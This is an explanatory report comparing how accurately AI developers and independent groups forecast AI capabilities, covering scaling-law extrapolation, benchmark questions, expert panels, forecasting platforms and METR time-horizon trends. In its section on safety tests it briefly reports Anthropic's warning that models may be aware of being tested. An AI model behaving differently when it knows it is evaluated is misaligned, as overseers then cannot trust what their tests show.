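# Comparing the accuracy of AI capability forecasts by developers and independent groups

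## What a capability forecast is and who makes one

A capability forecast is a statement about what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, or how well they will score on a test, by a given date. The companies that build the most advanced systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish forecasts in essays, interviews and safety documents. Outside groups publish them through survey panels, forecasting websites and research institutes. The forecasts often disagree by years, and officials, investors and safety researchers have to decide whose to act on. They can compare old forecasts with what happened, but how well this works depends on how the forecasts were worded.

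### The parts of a forecast question

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) asked 421 people questions such as "What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st 2025?" for *AI 2025 Forecasts*. Binksmith directs AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress to general readers. Dean and Lifland work at AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts and scenarios.

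SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks marked in a fixed way so that researchers can compare systems and track scores over time. Its 500 problems come from real reports of faults and missing features in public Python projects. The AI system receives the project's code and a description of the problem, and edits the code. Test programs then check whether the edit works. The score is the percentage of problems solved. A system that scores 90% cannot necessarily do 90% of a programmer's job, because the score covers only these problems under these conditions.

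The question has four parts: a quantity, a deadline, a source of truth and a form of answer.

The quantity being forecast, the highest score any system has reached, depends on how many attempts the system gets. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3 with a reported score of 71.7%. Binksmith and colleagues did not count it because, by their account, it was the best of five attempts, and a working programmer cannot submit five fixes and have hidden tests choose the best one. The best score they accepted that month was 62%. Yet Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a later analysis of the same survey, gives 71.7%, almost ten points higher, as the starting point for people who answered after the o3 announcement.

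A deadline makes it possible for a forecast to fail. Someone who predicts a score of 90% "eventually" can always ask for more time.

A forecast question's source of truth is the person, page or dataset whose figure decides the outcome. Manifold, a site where people bet play money, copied the question as *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st 2025?* and named AI Digest as its source. Its rules also exclude any system whose computing power costs more than paying a human to do the same work, and they allow AI Digest's figure to be lowered if a model had seen the problems in training. A different Manifold market, *Best Lab on SWE-Bench Verified EOY 2025*, relies on the companies' own press releases. The two sources can give different results. One trader on the first market complained that OpenAI reported its score on only 477 of the 500 problems. A market that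 relies on press releases can use that score as reported, but an outside judge has to decide whether to accept it.

Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*, a blog's call for contest entries, makes the same correction to a political question. It changes "Will Congress do a good job?" to whether Congress's approval rating will exceed 40% on a given day, and then to what a named newspaper's tracker will show.

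Many recent forecasts predict an AI system's time horizon instead of a benchmark score. The research organisation METR popularised time horizons. Researchers first time skilled people on a range of tasks, then run the system on the same tasks. Its success rate generally falls as the tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the system succeeds at a given rate, usually 50%. At that rate, a two-hour horizon means the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the system itself may finish in minutes. jessicata, a blogger who collects AI predictions each year on the forum LessWrong, quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as expecting this horizon to double about every 170 days and to reach two weeks around the start of 2028.

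### The forms an answer can take

Forecasts about SWE-bench Verified have taken almost every form, which makes it easy to see what information each form gives an evaluator.

Respondents to the AI Digest survey each gave a single number. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, this was their median, the score they thought equally likely to prove too high or too low, and the group's forecast was the median of those medians. An evaluator can judge a single number by its distance from the outcome, but that distance doesn't reflect how confident the respondent was. Two people who both answer 85 are rated equally accurate, even if one would be astonished by 80 and the other would not be surprised by 65.

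A distribution keeps that information. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, which ran the question under the same title, five forecasters had a median of 79.8 and put half their probability between 74.5 and 85.4. A group that Harvard's AI Safety Student Team brought to Metaculus in February 2025 had a much higher median of 94.2 and a narrower middle half, from 90.5 to 96.9. Manifold produces something similar by dividing the range into brackets and letting traders price each one. Evaluators can score all of these directly, but if a forecast gives only three quartiles, someone has to fill in the extremes of the distribution.

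Some forecasts give the probability that an event will happen. *AI and Its Consequences* gives an 85% chance that a frontier system will score over 90% on the benchmark by the end of August 2026. This forecast can also be scored, but a single forecast of this kind reveals little about the forecaster, because even when someone judges 85% chances perfectly, the event fails to happen about 15 times in 100.

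Forecasters can also fix a benchmark score and predict when a model will reach it. In Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024), thirteen forecasters gave a median date of September 2025, with the middle half of the forecast running from March 2025 to July 2026. Such a forecast is easy to evaluate once a model reaches that score. Until then, an evaluator knows only that the dates already past were wrong, and Metaculus scheduled this question to stay open until the end of 2061.

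Forecasts of dates and forecasts of scores can be converted into each other, which can expose a disagreement. A median date of September 2025 for reaching 90% implies a better than even chance of reaching it by the end of that year. The five forecasters who gave a distribution had their upper quartile at 85.4, so they put that chance below one in four. A reader who saw only "September 2025" and "79.8" would hardly notice the gap, though it is weak evidence of a real disagreement because the crowds were tiny and probably answered at different times.

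Scenarios are harder to check because a story can't be marked right or wrong as a whole. *AI 2027*, which AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story of companies racing to build superhuman AI. But it includes a prediction of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* checks that figure and others like it.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting, surveys AI experts through a panel called LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked the experts what share of the panel would choose each as the best match for the world of 2030. The institute first reported the answer as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the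 panel, objected that the question hadn't asked for a probability, and the institute changed the wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". The institute can score that forecast in 2030, but it is a forecast of expert opinion rather than of AI progress.

Developers also make verbal claims, which are their most common form of public forecast. Binksmith and colleagues quote a safety document in which OpenAI says its models are close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and that it expects them "to cross this threshold in the near future". OpenAI defines the threshold but gives no date or probability. In jessicata's collection, Anthropic gives a date (late 2026 or early 2027) for systems whose intellect matches that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, but no test to settle whether such a system has arrived.

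A forecast can include a number and still be unclear. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. Readers of the collection disagreed about whether he meant lines of code or economically useful code, and whether he was referring to Anthropic or the software industry. An evaluator cannot score any of these claims until someone supplies the missing part, and the score then depends partly on that person's interpretation.

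### Developers and independent groups

In this report, a developer is a company that builds frontier AI models, meaning the most capable models of their time. The term includes the company's executives when they speak for it. An independent group is any forecaster outside the developers, whether a survey panel, a forecasting platform, a research institute or a single analyst.

A group counts as independent here if it is separate from the companies, but that does not make it neutral or typical. AI Digest recruited its respondents mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports that half of those respondents expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Murphy and colleagues instead built a panel of 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, alongside 1,400 members of the public and 60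 superforecasters.

Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Murphy and colleagues use the word for people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, or who did very well on the public site Good Judgment Open. The tournament was about geopolitics. A superforecaster's record is good evidence that they handle probabilities carefully, but weaker evidence that they can predict coding benchmark scores a year ahead.

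Some company staff answer independent surveys, including 20 of the LEAP experts, who worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) treated employees of AI companies as a separate group and asked them the same questions as economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. These answers are valuable because they come from insiders and evaluators can score them. They are still personal opinions that no company has endorsed, so they count here as part of the independent survey, not as the developer's forecast. The insiders who reply may also not be typical. Staff of top AI companies made up 18% of the people on LEAP's original invitation list but 8% of those who answered, so Murphy and colleagues corrected for the gap by giving the staff's replies more weight.

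This report counts developers' former employees as independent from the day they leave. Murphy and colleagues likewise sort their experts by current employer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI before he led AI Futures Project, is a prominent example. Such forecasters may still have inside knowledge, loyalties or grievances, so their work history is relevant when reading their forecasts.

Evaluators that need developers' cooperation are the hardest to classify. METR depends on developers for early access to unreleased models. *Epoch impact report 2025* describes Epoch AI's public collection of benchmark results, which combines its own tests with scores reported by developers, and a capabilities index that grew out of work with Google DeepMind researchers. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of very hard mathematics, and, according to Binksmith and colleagues, holds the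 problems and solutions except for a set of 50. These organisations are independent as forecasters, because no developer approves their predictions, but the data they use are less independent.

Independent forecasters can also have conflicts of interest. AI Futures Project staff entered the AI Digest survey while their colleague Lifland was judging the outcomes of its questions and choosing the scoring method. He disclosed this and kept his own name off the leaderboard.

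### Why the comparison matters, and why it is difficult

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for RAND, a US policy research organisation, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Language models did the primary drafting, which RAND's researchers directed and checked. According to the review, some leaders of AI companies expect artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can, within one to four years. If those leaders are right, governments will have to prepare much faster than they otherwise would, and they may still not be ready in time. Safety planners also have to decide how fast to prepare, on a smaller scale, because safeguards against a dangerous capability have to be ready before a model has it. Investors fund data centres based on similar forecasts.

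It is not obvious in advance whether to trust developers' forecasts or those of independent groups. Developers see unreleased models and internal measurements, and Sarma and colleagues accept that the companies are best placed to track how much AI is speeding up their own research. But developers also raise money and recruit staff on the promise of rapid progress, so Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Only a record of resolved forecasts could show whether developers' better information has mattered more than their self-interest, and Sarma and colleagues find that the field still lacks such a record.

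The main obstacle to comparing their forecasts is that developers and independent groups rarely answer the same question in the same form. Murphy and colleagues conclude that their median expert expects much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do, but those executives never took the survey. The researchers instead used the executives' public remarks about human-level or superhuman AI arriving between 2026 and 2029, and compared them with the survey's rapid scenario as the nearest match. Differences in wording can easily affect forecasts more than differences in belief. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers with a median forecast of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, two milestones that sound alike. They add that even when the definition is fixed, changing how the question is framed can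 move the answer by ten to 15 years.

No published study appears to score developers and independent groups on one shared set of questions.

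## How AI developers produce their forecasts

Developers' most precise forecasts are about their own training runs. A frontier model costs too much to train repeatedly with different settings, so developers first train much smaller models and use them to predict how the large one will perform. Developers also base forecasts on safety tests, staff surveys and executives' interpretations of internal results. These forecasts are closer to what the public wants to know but harder to check.

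### Predicting a large model from small ones

In pretraining, the first stage of training, researchers train a language model on a huge body of text to predict each next token, which is a word or part of a word. They measure its errors with a quantity called loss. If the model gave a probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. Researchers report the average loss over text they kept out of training, and a lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69.

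To forecast the loss of a large model, researchers train a series of small ones in the same way, each with a different amount of compute (the number of arithmetic operations that training takes). They record each model's final loss and look for the values of a, b and c that make this formula fit:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is compute and L(C) is the final loss. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in compute. The constant c is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is never fully predictable. Developers then put the planned run's compute into the formula to forecast its final loss.

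Suppose, with invented numbers, that three small runs use 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and end with losses of 2.00, 1.80 and 1.64. If the floor c is 1, the loss above the floor is 1.00, 0.80 and 0.64. That part falls by a fifth with each tenfold increase in compute, so a run with a million units should end with a loss of about 1.26. But a floor of 0.8 also fits the three small runs to within 0.01, and it gives about 1.21 for the large one. The two curves are almost the same over the range of the small runs, but the gap between them widens with further extrapolation.

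The best-known public use of the method is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made its prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without looking at partial results. OpenAI says the curve predicted the final loss with high accuracy and shows the match on a graph, but gives no figure for the error.

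OpenAI also tried to predict a skill. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems that each ask for a Python function, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate:

−(average of log pass rate) = αC^−k

α and k are positive constants. OpenAI registered these predictions before training finished. They are for the average logarithm of the model's pass rate on each problem, not the ordinary benchmark score. If a model solves one problem in 90% of attempts and another in 10%, its ordinary average is 50%, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 30%, because hard problems lower that average much more. The 67% that OpenAI reports for GPT-4 on HumanEval is an ordinary score, so readers can't compare it with the forecast.

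OpenAI also left the benchmark's 15 hardest problems out of the forecast because very low pass rates are difficult to estimate from small models. This omission matters because safety planners care most about what small models cannot do yet. OpenAI sorted the remaining problems into six groups by difficulty and published the graph for the third-easiest group. It says the other predictions were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and data, so nobody outside the company could repeat the calculation.

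Extrapolation would have failed badly on at least one task in the same report, Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on the task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta forecast its flagship model's scores on ordinary benchmarks. Meta's researchers first used small training runs to relate compute to the probability that a model gives to a benchmark's correct answers. They then related that probability to the benchmark score with an S-shaped curve. The small runs used between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 operations, while the flagship used 3.8 × 10^25, about 3,800 times as many as the largest of them. To fill in more of the S-curve, the researchers added older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small runs but were trained on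 different data. On ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, the forecast was slightly below the flagship's actual score.

### Why predicted loss does not settle performance

Loss is an average over every kind of text in the sample, but a benchmark score depends on a small part of what a model has learned. A model's loss can fall because it predicts boilerplate better, even if it is no better at arithmetic.

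In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on 18 of them (39%) improved steadily as loss fell. Scores on the other tasks jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, got worse, fluctuated or showed no trend. Small choices could also reverse a result. For example, models trained on one collection of web text looked better at a question-answering task than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on program code.

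*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces a difficulty specific to forecasting multiple-choice scores to the probabilities that models give wrong answers. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 30%, but raises the probability of one wrong answer from 15% to 35%. Its loss on the right answer has improved, but it now chooses the wrong one. A forecast of only the right answer's probability, like the first step of Meta's method, cannot predict this mistake.

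Some newer results are more encouraging. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) predict benchmark accuracy directly from compute, without first predicting loss. In 130 training experiments at Apple, they found that the negative logarithm of accuracy falls as a power of compute on 12 popular benchmarks. When they fitted this law to smaller runs, its predictions for larger ones were off by two percentage points on average, and by almost six on a set of grade-school maths problems. They argue that a two-step method does worse because the errors of the two steps compound. Still, their largest test model used only 6.7 times the compute of the runs in the fit, whereas OpenAI and Meta had to extrapolate a thousandfold or more. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), published a month later, still describes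 reliable prediction of task scores as a challenge.

The small runs need more care than they usually get. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested how many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, researchers must try at each model size before a scaling law appears. With four combinations the researchers saw no law, and with 16 they could not estimate one reliably. With 64 the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. Their models were tiny compared with frontier models, and they warn that extrapolating loss compounds small errors even after good tuning. Outsiders who see a company's forecast but not its small runs cannot judge how well the company carried them out.

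The same researchers rely on an earlier finding that two models with equal loss have equal capabilities if they were trained on the same data. This helps a developer compare two designs. But developers can't use it to predict which capabilities a model will have at a loss that no model has reached, and it may not hold when a developer changes its training data from one generation to the next.

### What OpenAI's perplexity figures let outsiders check

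In November 2026 OpenAI published internal data of this kind, which outsiders rarely see. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports the log-perplexity (another name for loss) of the company's models since GPT-3.5. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the probability that a model typically gave to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

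Pachocki also forecasts that further "transformative capabilities" should appear when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He does not know what they will be and gives no date for reaching that range. If OpenAI keeps publishing, readers will be able to see when a model reaches it, but they will have trouble judging the rest of the forecast because almost any impressive new ability could count as transformative. Pachocki acknowledges that it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss.

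Outsiders cannot reproduce the figures, because OpenAI measured them on its own internal code. Microsoft has come closest by running its MAI-2 Base model on the same test data, with OpenAI's permission. It reported 0.819, a figure quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Both companies split text into the same tokens, so their numbers are comparable, but Microsoft tested only its own model and did not audit OpenAI's. Some readers also doubt parts of the graph. OpenAI changed how it split text after GPT-4 and may not have corrected for the change, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from the measurement.

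The larger problem is that even a perfect forecast of pretraining loss, made in 2023, would have missed most of the later improvement in OpenAI's models. thezvi points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. Over that time the models improved mostly through later stages of training and through reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.

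Pachocki also lists the unknown floor, the constant c in the formula, as a weakness. In the invented example above, two floors that fitted the small runs about equally well gave predictions 0.05 apart. That is more than half the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which was 0.08 by OpenAI's figures.

### Safety tests, staff surveys and internal results

Large developers also publish safety frameworks, which describe dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. Staff test each new model for these capabilities and judge how close the next one may come to having them. For example, OpenAI warned, without giving a date, that its models would soon help novices create known biological threats.

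Such a warning is hard to compare with a survey answer, even with a date attached. It makes sense for a company to give the warning before the event is more likely than not, because preparing too late may cause great harm, while preparing too early wastes some money and delays a product. An evaluator who treats the warning as a median forecast will make a careful company look like a poor forecaster.

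Testers can also miss a model's abilities. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic, in a draft of its share prospectus, tells investors that training can give a model unexpected abilities, and that the company may discover them only after releasing the model. Anthropic adds that models may be aware of being tested, which limits what the tests can establish.

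Staff surveys measure uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up human work. In Anthropic's surveys, employees' estimate of uplift in coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. To turn this into a forecast, an analyst can subtract 1 from each estimate to get the extra speed, then extend its growth. The extra speed rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months.

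Employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. A METR study of programmers found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. If employees always exaggerate the extra speed by the same factor, its growth rate is still correct, but the starting point is too high, which alone can move a forecast by months. Suppose the extra speed (uplift minus 1) doubles every five months. Uplift would then reach 20 in about 13 months if it starts at 4, and in about 21 months if it starts at 2. The employees' average answer is public, but it measures their opinion, and analysts have to make the forecast themselves.

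Executives draw on a wider mixture of internal evidence. Pachocki describes researchers watching solutions to open mathematical problems arrive one after another in a single Slack thread. He reasons that deep learning research could see a similar burst, conceivably as soon as 2027. Readers do not have the data behind this account, and Pachocki notes that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does. In a separate account of its research data, OpenAI is cautious about the same kind of inference. It says that faster coding and more experiments are easy to measure, but that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the new bottlenecks, and that a shortage of compute may also slow progress.

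### Forecasts and targets

Companies often describe what they intend to build as if they were predicting it. A forecast is what someone expects to happen, while a target is what they are trying to bring about, and they may set it above or below what they expect. OpenAI's goal of an automated research intern by September 2026 was a target. A developer can move staff and compute towards a target, and if it also wrote the definition, it can decide what counts as success. Reaching the target shows that the company could do what it planned, but it is weaker evidence that the company can foresee progress in the field.

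Release dates are targets too. In 2024 Anthropic said it would release a large model called Claude 3.5 Opus later that year, but the model did not appear. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* gives two explanations. Bloomberg reported that the timetable had slipped, in a wider story about disappointing training runs. The research firm SemiAnalysis said that the model had performed well and that Anthropic was using it to improve a smaller, cheaper one. If SemiAnalysis is right, the model met Anthropic's technical expectations and the company missed the date because of a business decision, so the missed date should not be counted as a failed capability forecast.

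### What companies tell investors

US law constrains what a company predicts only when it sells shares. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 offers a "safe harbour" from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements, for instance when a company labels them as such and attaches meaningful warnings. But it protects only companies that already file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and it excludes initial public offerings, in which a company first sells shares to the public. In those offerings, section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes the company liable for materially false or misleading statements in its registration document, and investors don't have to prove that it meant to deceive them. A forecast doesn't break the law just because it turns out wrong, but a company going public has good reason to avoid specific predictions and to list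 every risk it can think of.

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement for an initial public offering, and it published the document later in the year. Of its 335 pages, 93 cover risks. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning that progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", now that models contribute to the company's own research. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports another warning, that models could pass their flaws on to the models they help build. The capability statements in these two reports describe possibilities and give no dates or probabilities. The finance scholar Jay Ritter told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks, so a risk's inclusion is weak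 evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks it is. In September, outside the filing, Amodei had given a timeframe of six to 12 months for one dangerous capability.

Securities law can also discourage developers from publishing useful data. After OpenAI published its perplexity figures, several commentators asked Anthropic to do the same. thezvi replied that Anthropic was in the quiet period after its share offering, which would last until 14 December, and that if it published a new figure, investors could sue under section 11 of the Securities Act because the prospectus had left it out.

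### Inside knowledge and incentives

Developers have a clear advantage over everyone else because they see their models first. OpenAI's staff knew that a new model was solving open mathematical problems before anyone outside could include it in a forecast. Developers also know their own plans. Each new GPT generation had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, so an outsider who extended that trend would have expected about 10^27 operations for GPT-5's pretraining. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, which OpenAI did not need to estimate because it made the decision. Developers also choose when to release a model and which scores to publish, and many public forecasting questions depend on both.

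Outsiders change their forecasts when better information about a developer comes out. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast on certain benchmarks as a year earlier. AI Futures Project then brought its timeline forward by five months and called METR's findings its biggest new piece of evidence, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026).

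This advantage probably matters most for the next model or two, because a company that has already trained a model is partly reporting what it has seen. Nobody has seen a model that will be built in 2032. Insiders can be surprised even over short periods. Understanding AI recounts that in late 2024, Bloomberg reported that a coming version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations. The Information reported that Orion, which OpenAI had intended as the successor to GPT-4, was a much smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3.

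Developers also have incentives to forecast rapid progress. Anthropic hoped to raise as much as $100 billion, according to Hindustan Times, and investors will pay more if they expect rapid progress. The company has a particular stake in the forecast that AI can be used to build better AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads this as the core business plan in the company's filing, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it cannot do this. Forecasting rapid progress also helps with recruiting, because ambitious researchers want to work where they think the breakthroughs will happen.

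A developer's policy goals can bias its forecasts in either direction. A company that wants shared limits on development, as Pachocki does, has a reason to stress how fast progress will be, while one that fears new regulation has a reason to play it down. Readers therefore cannot tell from a motive alone whether a particular forecast is wrong, or in which direction. OpenAI's perplexity figures supported its policy proposal, but publishing them also put OpenAI at a disadvantage by showing competitors how far it had progressed, which is some reason to take the figures seriously.

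Selective publication may distort the record more than exaggeration does. OpenAI published its successful prediction of GPT-4's loss, while journalists revealed the disappointing results for Orion. Even if every forecast a company publishes is honest, the published set can mislead, and outsiders cannot correct for this unless they know how many forecasts the company did not publish.

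## How independent groups produce their forecasts

Independent groups rarely see a model before its release. Some forecast by collecting the judgments of many people, and others by extending a trend in measured performance. The most detailed forecasts of 2026 combine the two methods. All the groups rely on developers for part of their evidence, some far more heavily than others.

### Expert panels

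The Forecasting Research Institute began surveying its LEAP panel in June 2025 and plans to send it new questions every month until 2028. Of the panel's 339 experts, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry, 68 are economists and 119 work on AI policy. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the questions, so the institute can compare the groups.

Each round has a theme, such as robotics or AI in science. Some questions start out open-ended. For example, the institute asked panelists to describe AI's cognitive limitations in their own words, then turned the most common answers into a question with a checkable outcome for the next round. Panelists give a probability or a number for a stated date and explain their reasoning. Their explanations from the first three rounds total 1.7 million words. In one question, panelists forecast the share of US ride-hailing trips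 that self-driving cars will make by the end of 2030. That share was 0.27% in late 2024. The median expert forecast 20%, the median member of the public 12% and the median superforecaster 8%.

For most questions the institute's headline figure is the median of the experts' answers, so a few extreme answers hardly affect it. The institute also reports how much the experts disagree. Their median forecast is a 60% chance that by 2040 AI will substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. But a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

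The institute found almost no difference between types of expert. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. This seems to contradict the common belief that people in the AI industry expect faster progress than economists do. However, only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked at the five AI companies the institute counted as leading, so the result is weak evidence about developers' own staff.

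Who agrees to join a panel can bias its forecasts. The institute can give more weight to underrepresented groups, as it did for company staff, but only if it knows which groups are underrepresented. If people with strong opinions about AI are more willing to answer, reweighting by employer won't remove the bias. The public sample has a similar problem because it consists largely of people who were especially engaged in earlier studies. The institute weights their answers to match the US population, but these people probably still follow the news more closely than most Americans.

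Panels can also be slow to take in new evidence. LEAP's monthly rounds mostly cover new themes, and although the institute plans to repeat many questions, an answer from 2025 may circulate long after the panelist has changed their mind. Sarma and colleagues note that the median predicted date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer between two surveys of AI researchers held one year apart. Panelists also learn about AI mostly from released models and published scores, so their forecasts will tend to lag when a developer keeps a strong model to itself.

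### Forecasting platforms

Platforms such as Metaculus deal with slow updating by letting people change their forecasts at any time until a question closes. To forecast a number or a date, a forecaster adjusts the centre and width of a probability curve. Forecasters can also combine several curves, for instance to show two likely outcomes with little chance of anything in between.

Metaculus produces a crowd forecast from each person's latest answer, giving recent answers more weight than old ones. On yes-or-no questions it uses a weighted median. Suppose five people answered 20%, 25%, 30%, 60% and 65%, in that order, with weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. (Metaculus uses a different formula, but the principle is the same.) The ordinary median is 30%. The weighted median is the answer at which the weights, added up from the lowest answer, pass half their total of 15. Here that is 60%, because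 the two most recent answers carry 9 of the 15.

For questions about numbers and dates, Metaculus averages forecasters' probability curves. If one forecaster is sure that a benchmark score will fall between 70 and 80, and another with equal weight is sure it will fall between 90 and 100, the average curve has two humps and nothing between them. Its median could be anywhere from 80 to 90, a range that both forecasters rule out. Anyone who evaluates a platform's forecasts therefore needs the whole curve.

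Metaculus has also produced a separate forecast, alongside the crowd's, that gives more weight to people with a good record. Manifold uses no weighting formula. Traders who bet more move the price further, so their influence depends on how confident they are and how much play money they have.

These methods cannot make up for having few forecasters, or for forecasters who never update their answers. Giving the newest forecast more weight does not make it current if it is six months old. Platforms' forecasts do change over time, in one case by so much that the earlier and later ones can't both be close to the truth. According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasts based on Metaculus's definitions of weak and strong artificial general intelligence have gone from about 50 years away to about five.

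### Extending METR's time horizon

Trend extrapolation extends a line through past measurements instead of combining many people's forecasts. Forecasters most often extend METR's time horizon series, which involves two separate fits.

The first fit turns one model's results into a horizon. METR finds the curve that best relates the model's successes and failures to the length of the tasks:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

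Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. These figures imply that β is about 0.58, so each doubling of task length cuts the model's odds of success by about a third.

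Because that slope is gentle, the horizon is sensitive to small errors. If the model's true success rate on tasks of nearly five hours were 55% instead of 50%, its horizon would be about 40% longer. METR's upper limit for Opus 4.5's horizon was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to noise from limited test data.

The second fit turns many models' horizons into a trend. METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and draws a straight line, which amounts to assuming that the horizon doubles at a constant rate. To forecast from a starting horizon h₀, an analyst calculates:

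h = h₀ × 2^(days elapsed / doubling time)

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a revised version of its test with more long tasks and without some flawed ones. On this version Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. Anthropic released its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, 73 days later, on 5 February 2026. The forecast for that date depends on how far back the trend line starts:

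| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Forecast horizon for 5 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 197 days | 6.9 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7.9 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 9.4 hours |

METR measured Opus 4.6's time horizon at just under 12 hours, so even the forecast from the fastest trend was too low. The comparison is rough, because METR corrected its method in March, between the two measurements. The correction lowered the time horizons of recent models, so a corrected starting value would probably have made the forecasts even lower. One model above the trend line doesn't show that the trend has changed, because individual models scatter around it.

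The choice of starting year matters far more in longer forecasts. A year after Opus 4.5, the 197-day trend gives a horizon of about 19 hours and the 89-day trend gives about 92 hours. The fit statistics can't show which trend is right, because that depends on whether whatever sped up progress in 2024 will last.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several kinds of curve to part of the data and checks which best predicts the rest. It found strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, on three of four measures of capability. This is a better test than judging a chart by eye, but it can only detect a change in the trend after it has happened. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before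 2024. Part of the recent growth came from a rapid increase in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of a developer's computing power, the developer can't keep multiplying it so quickly.

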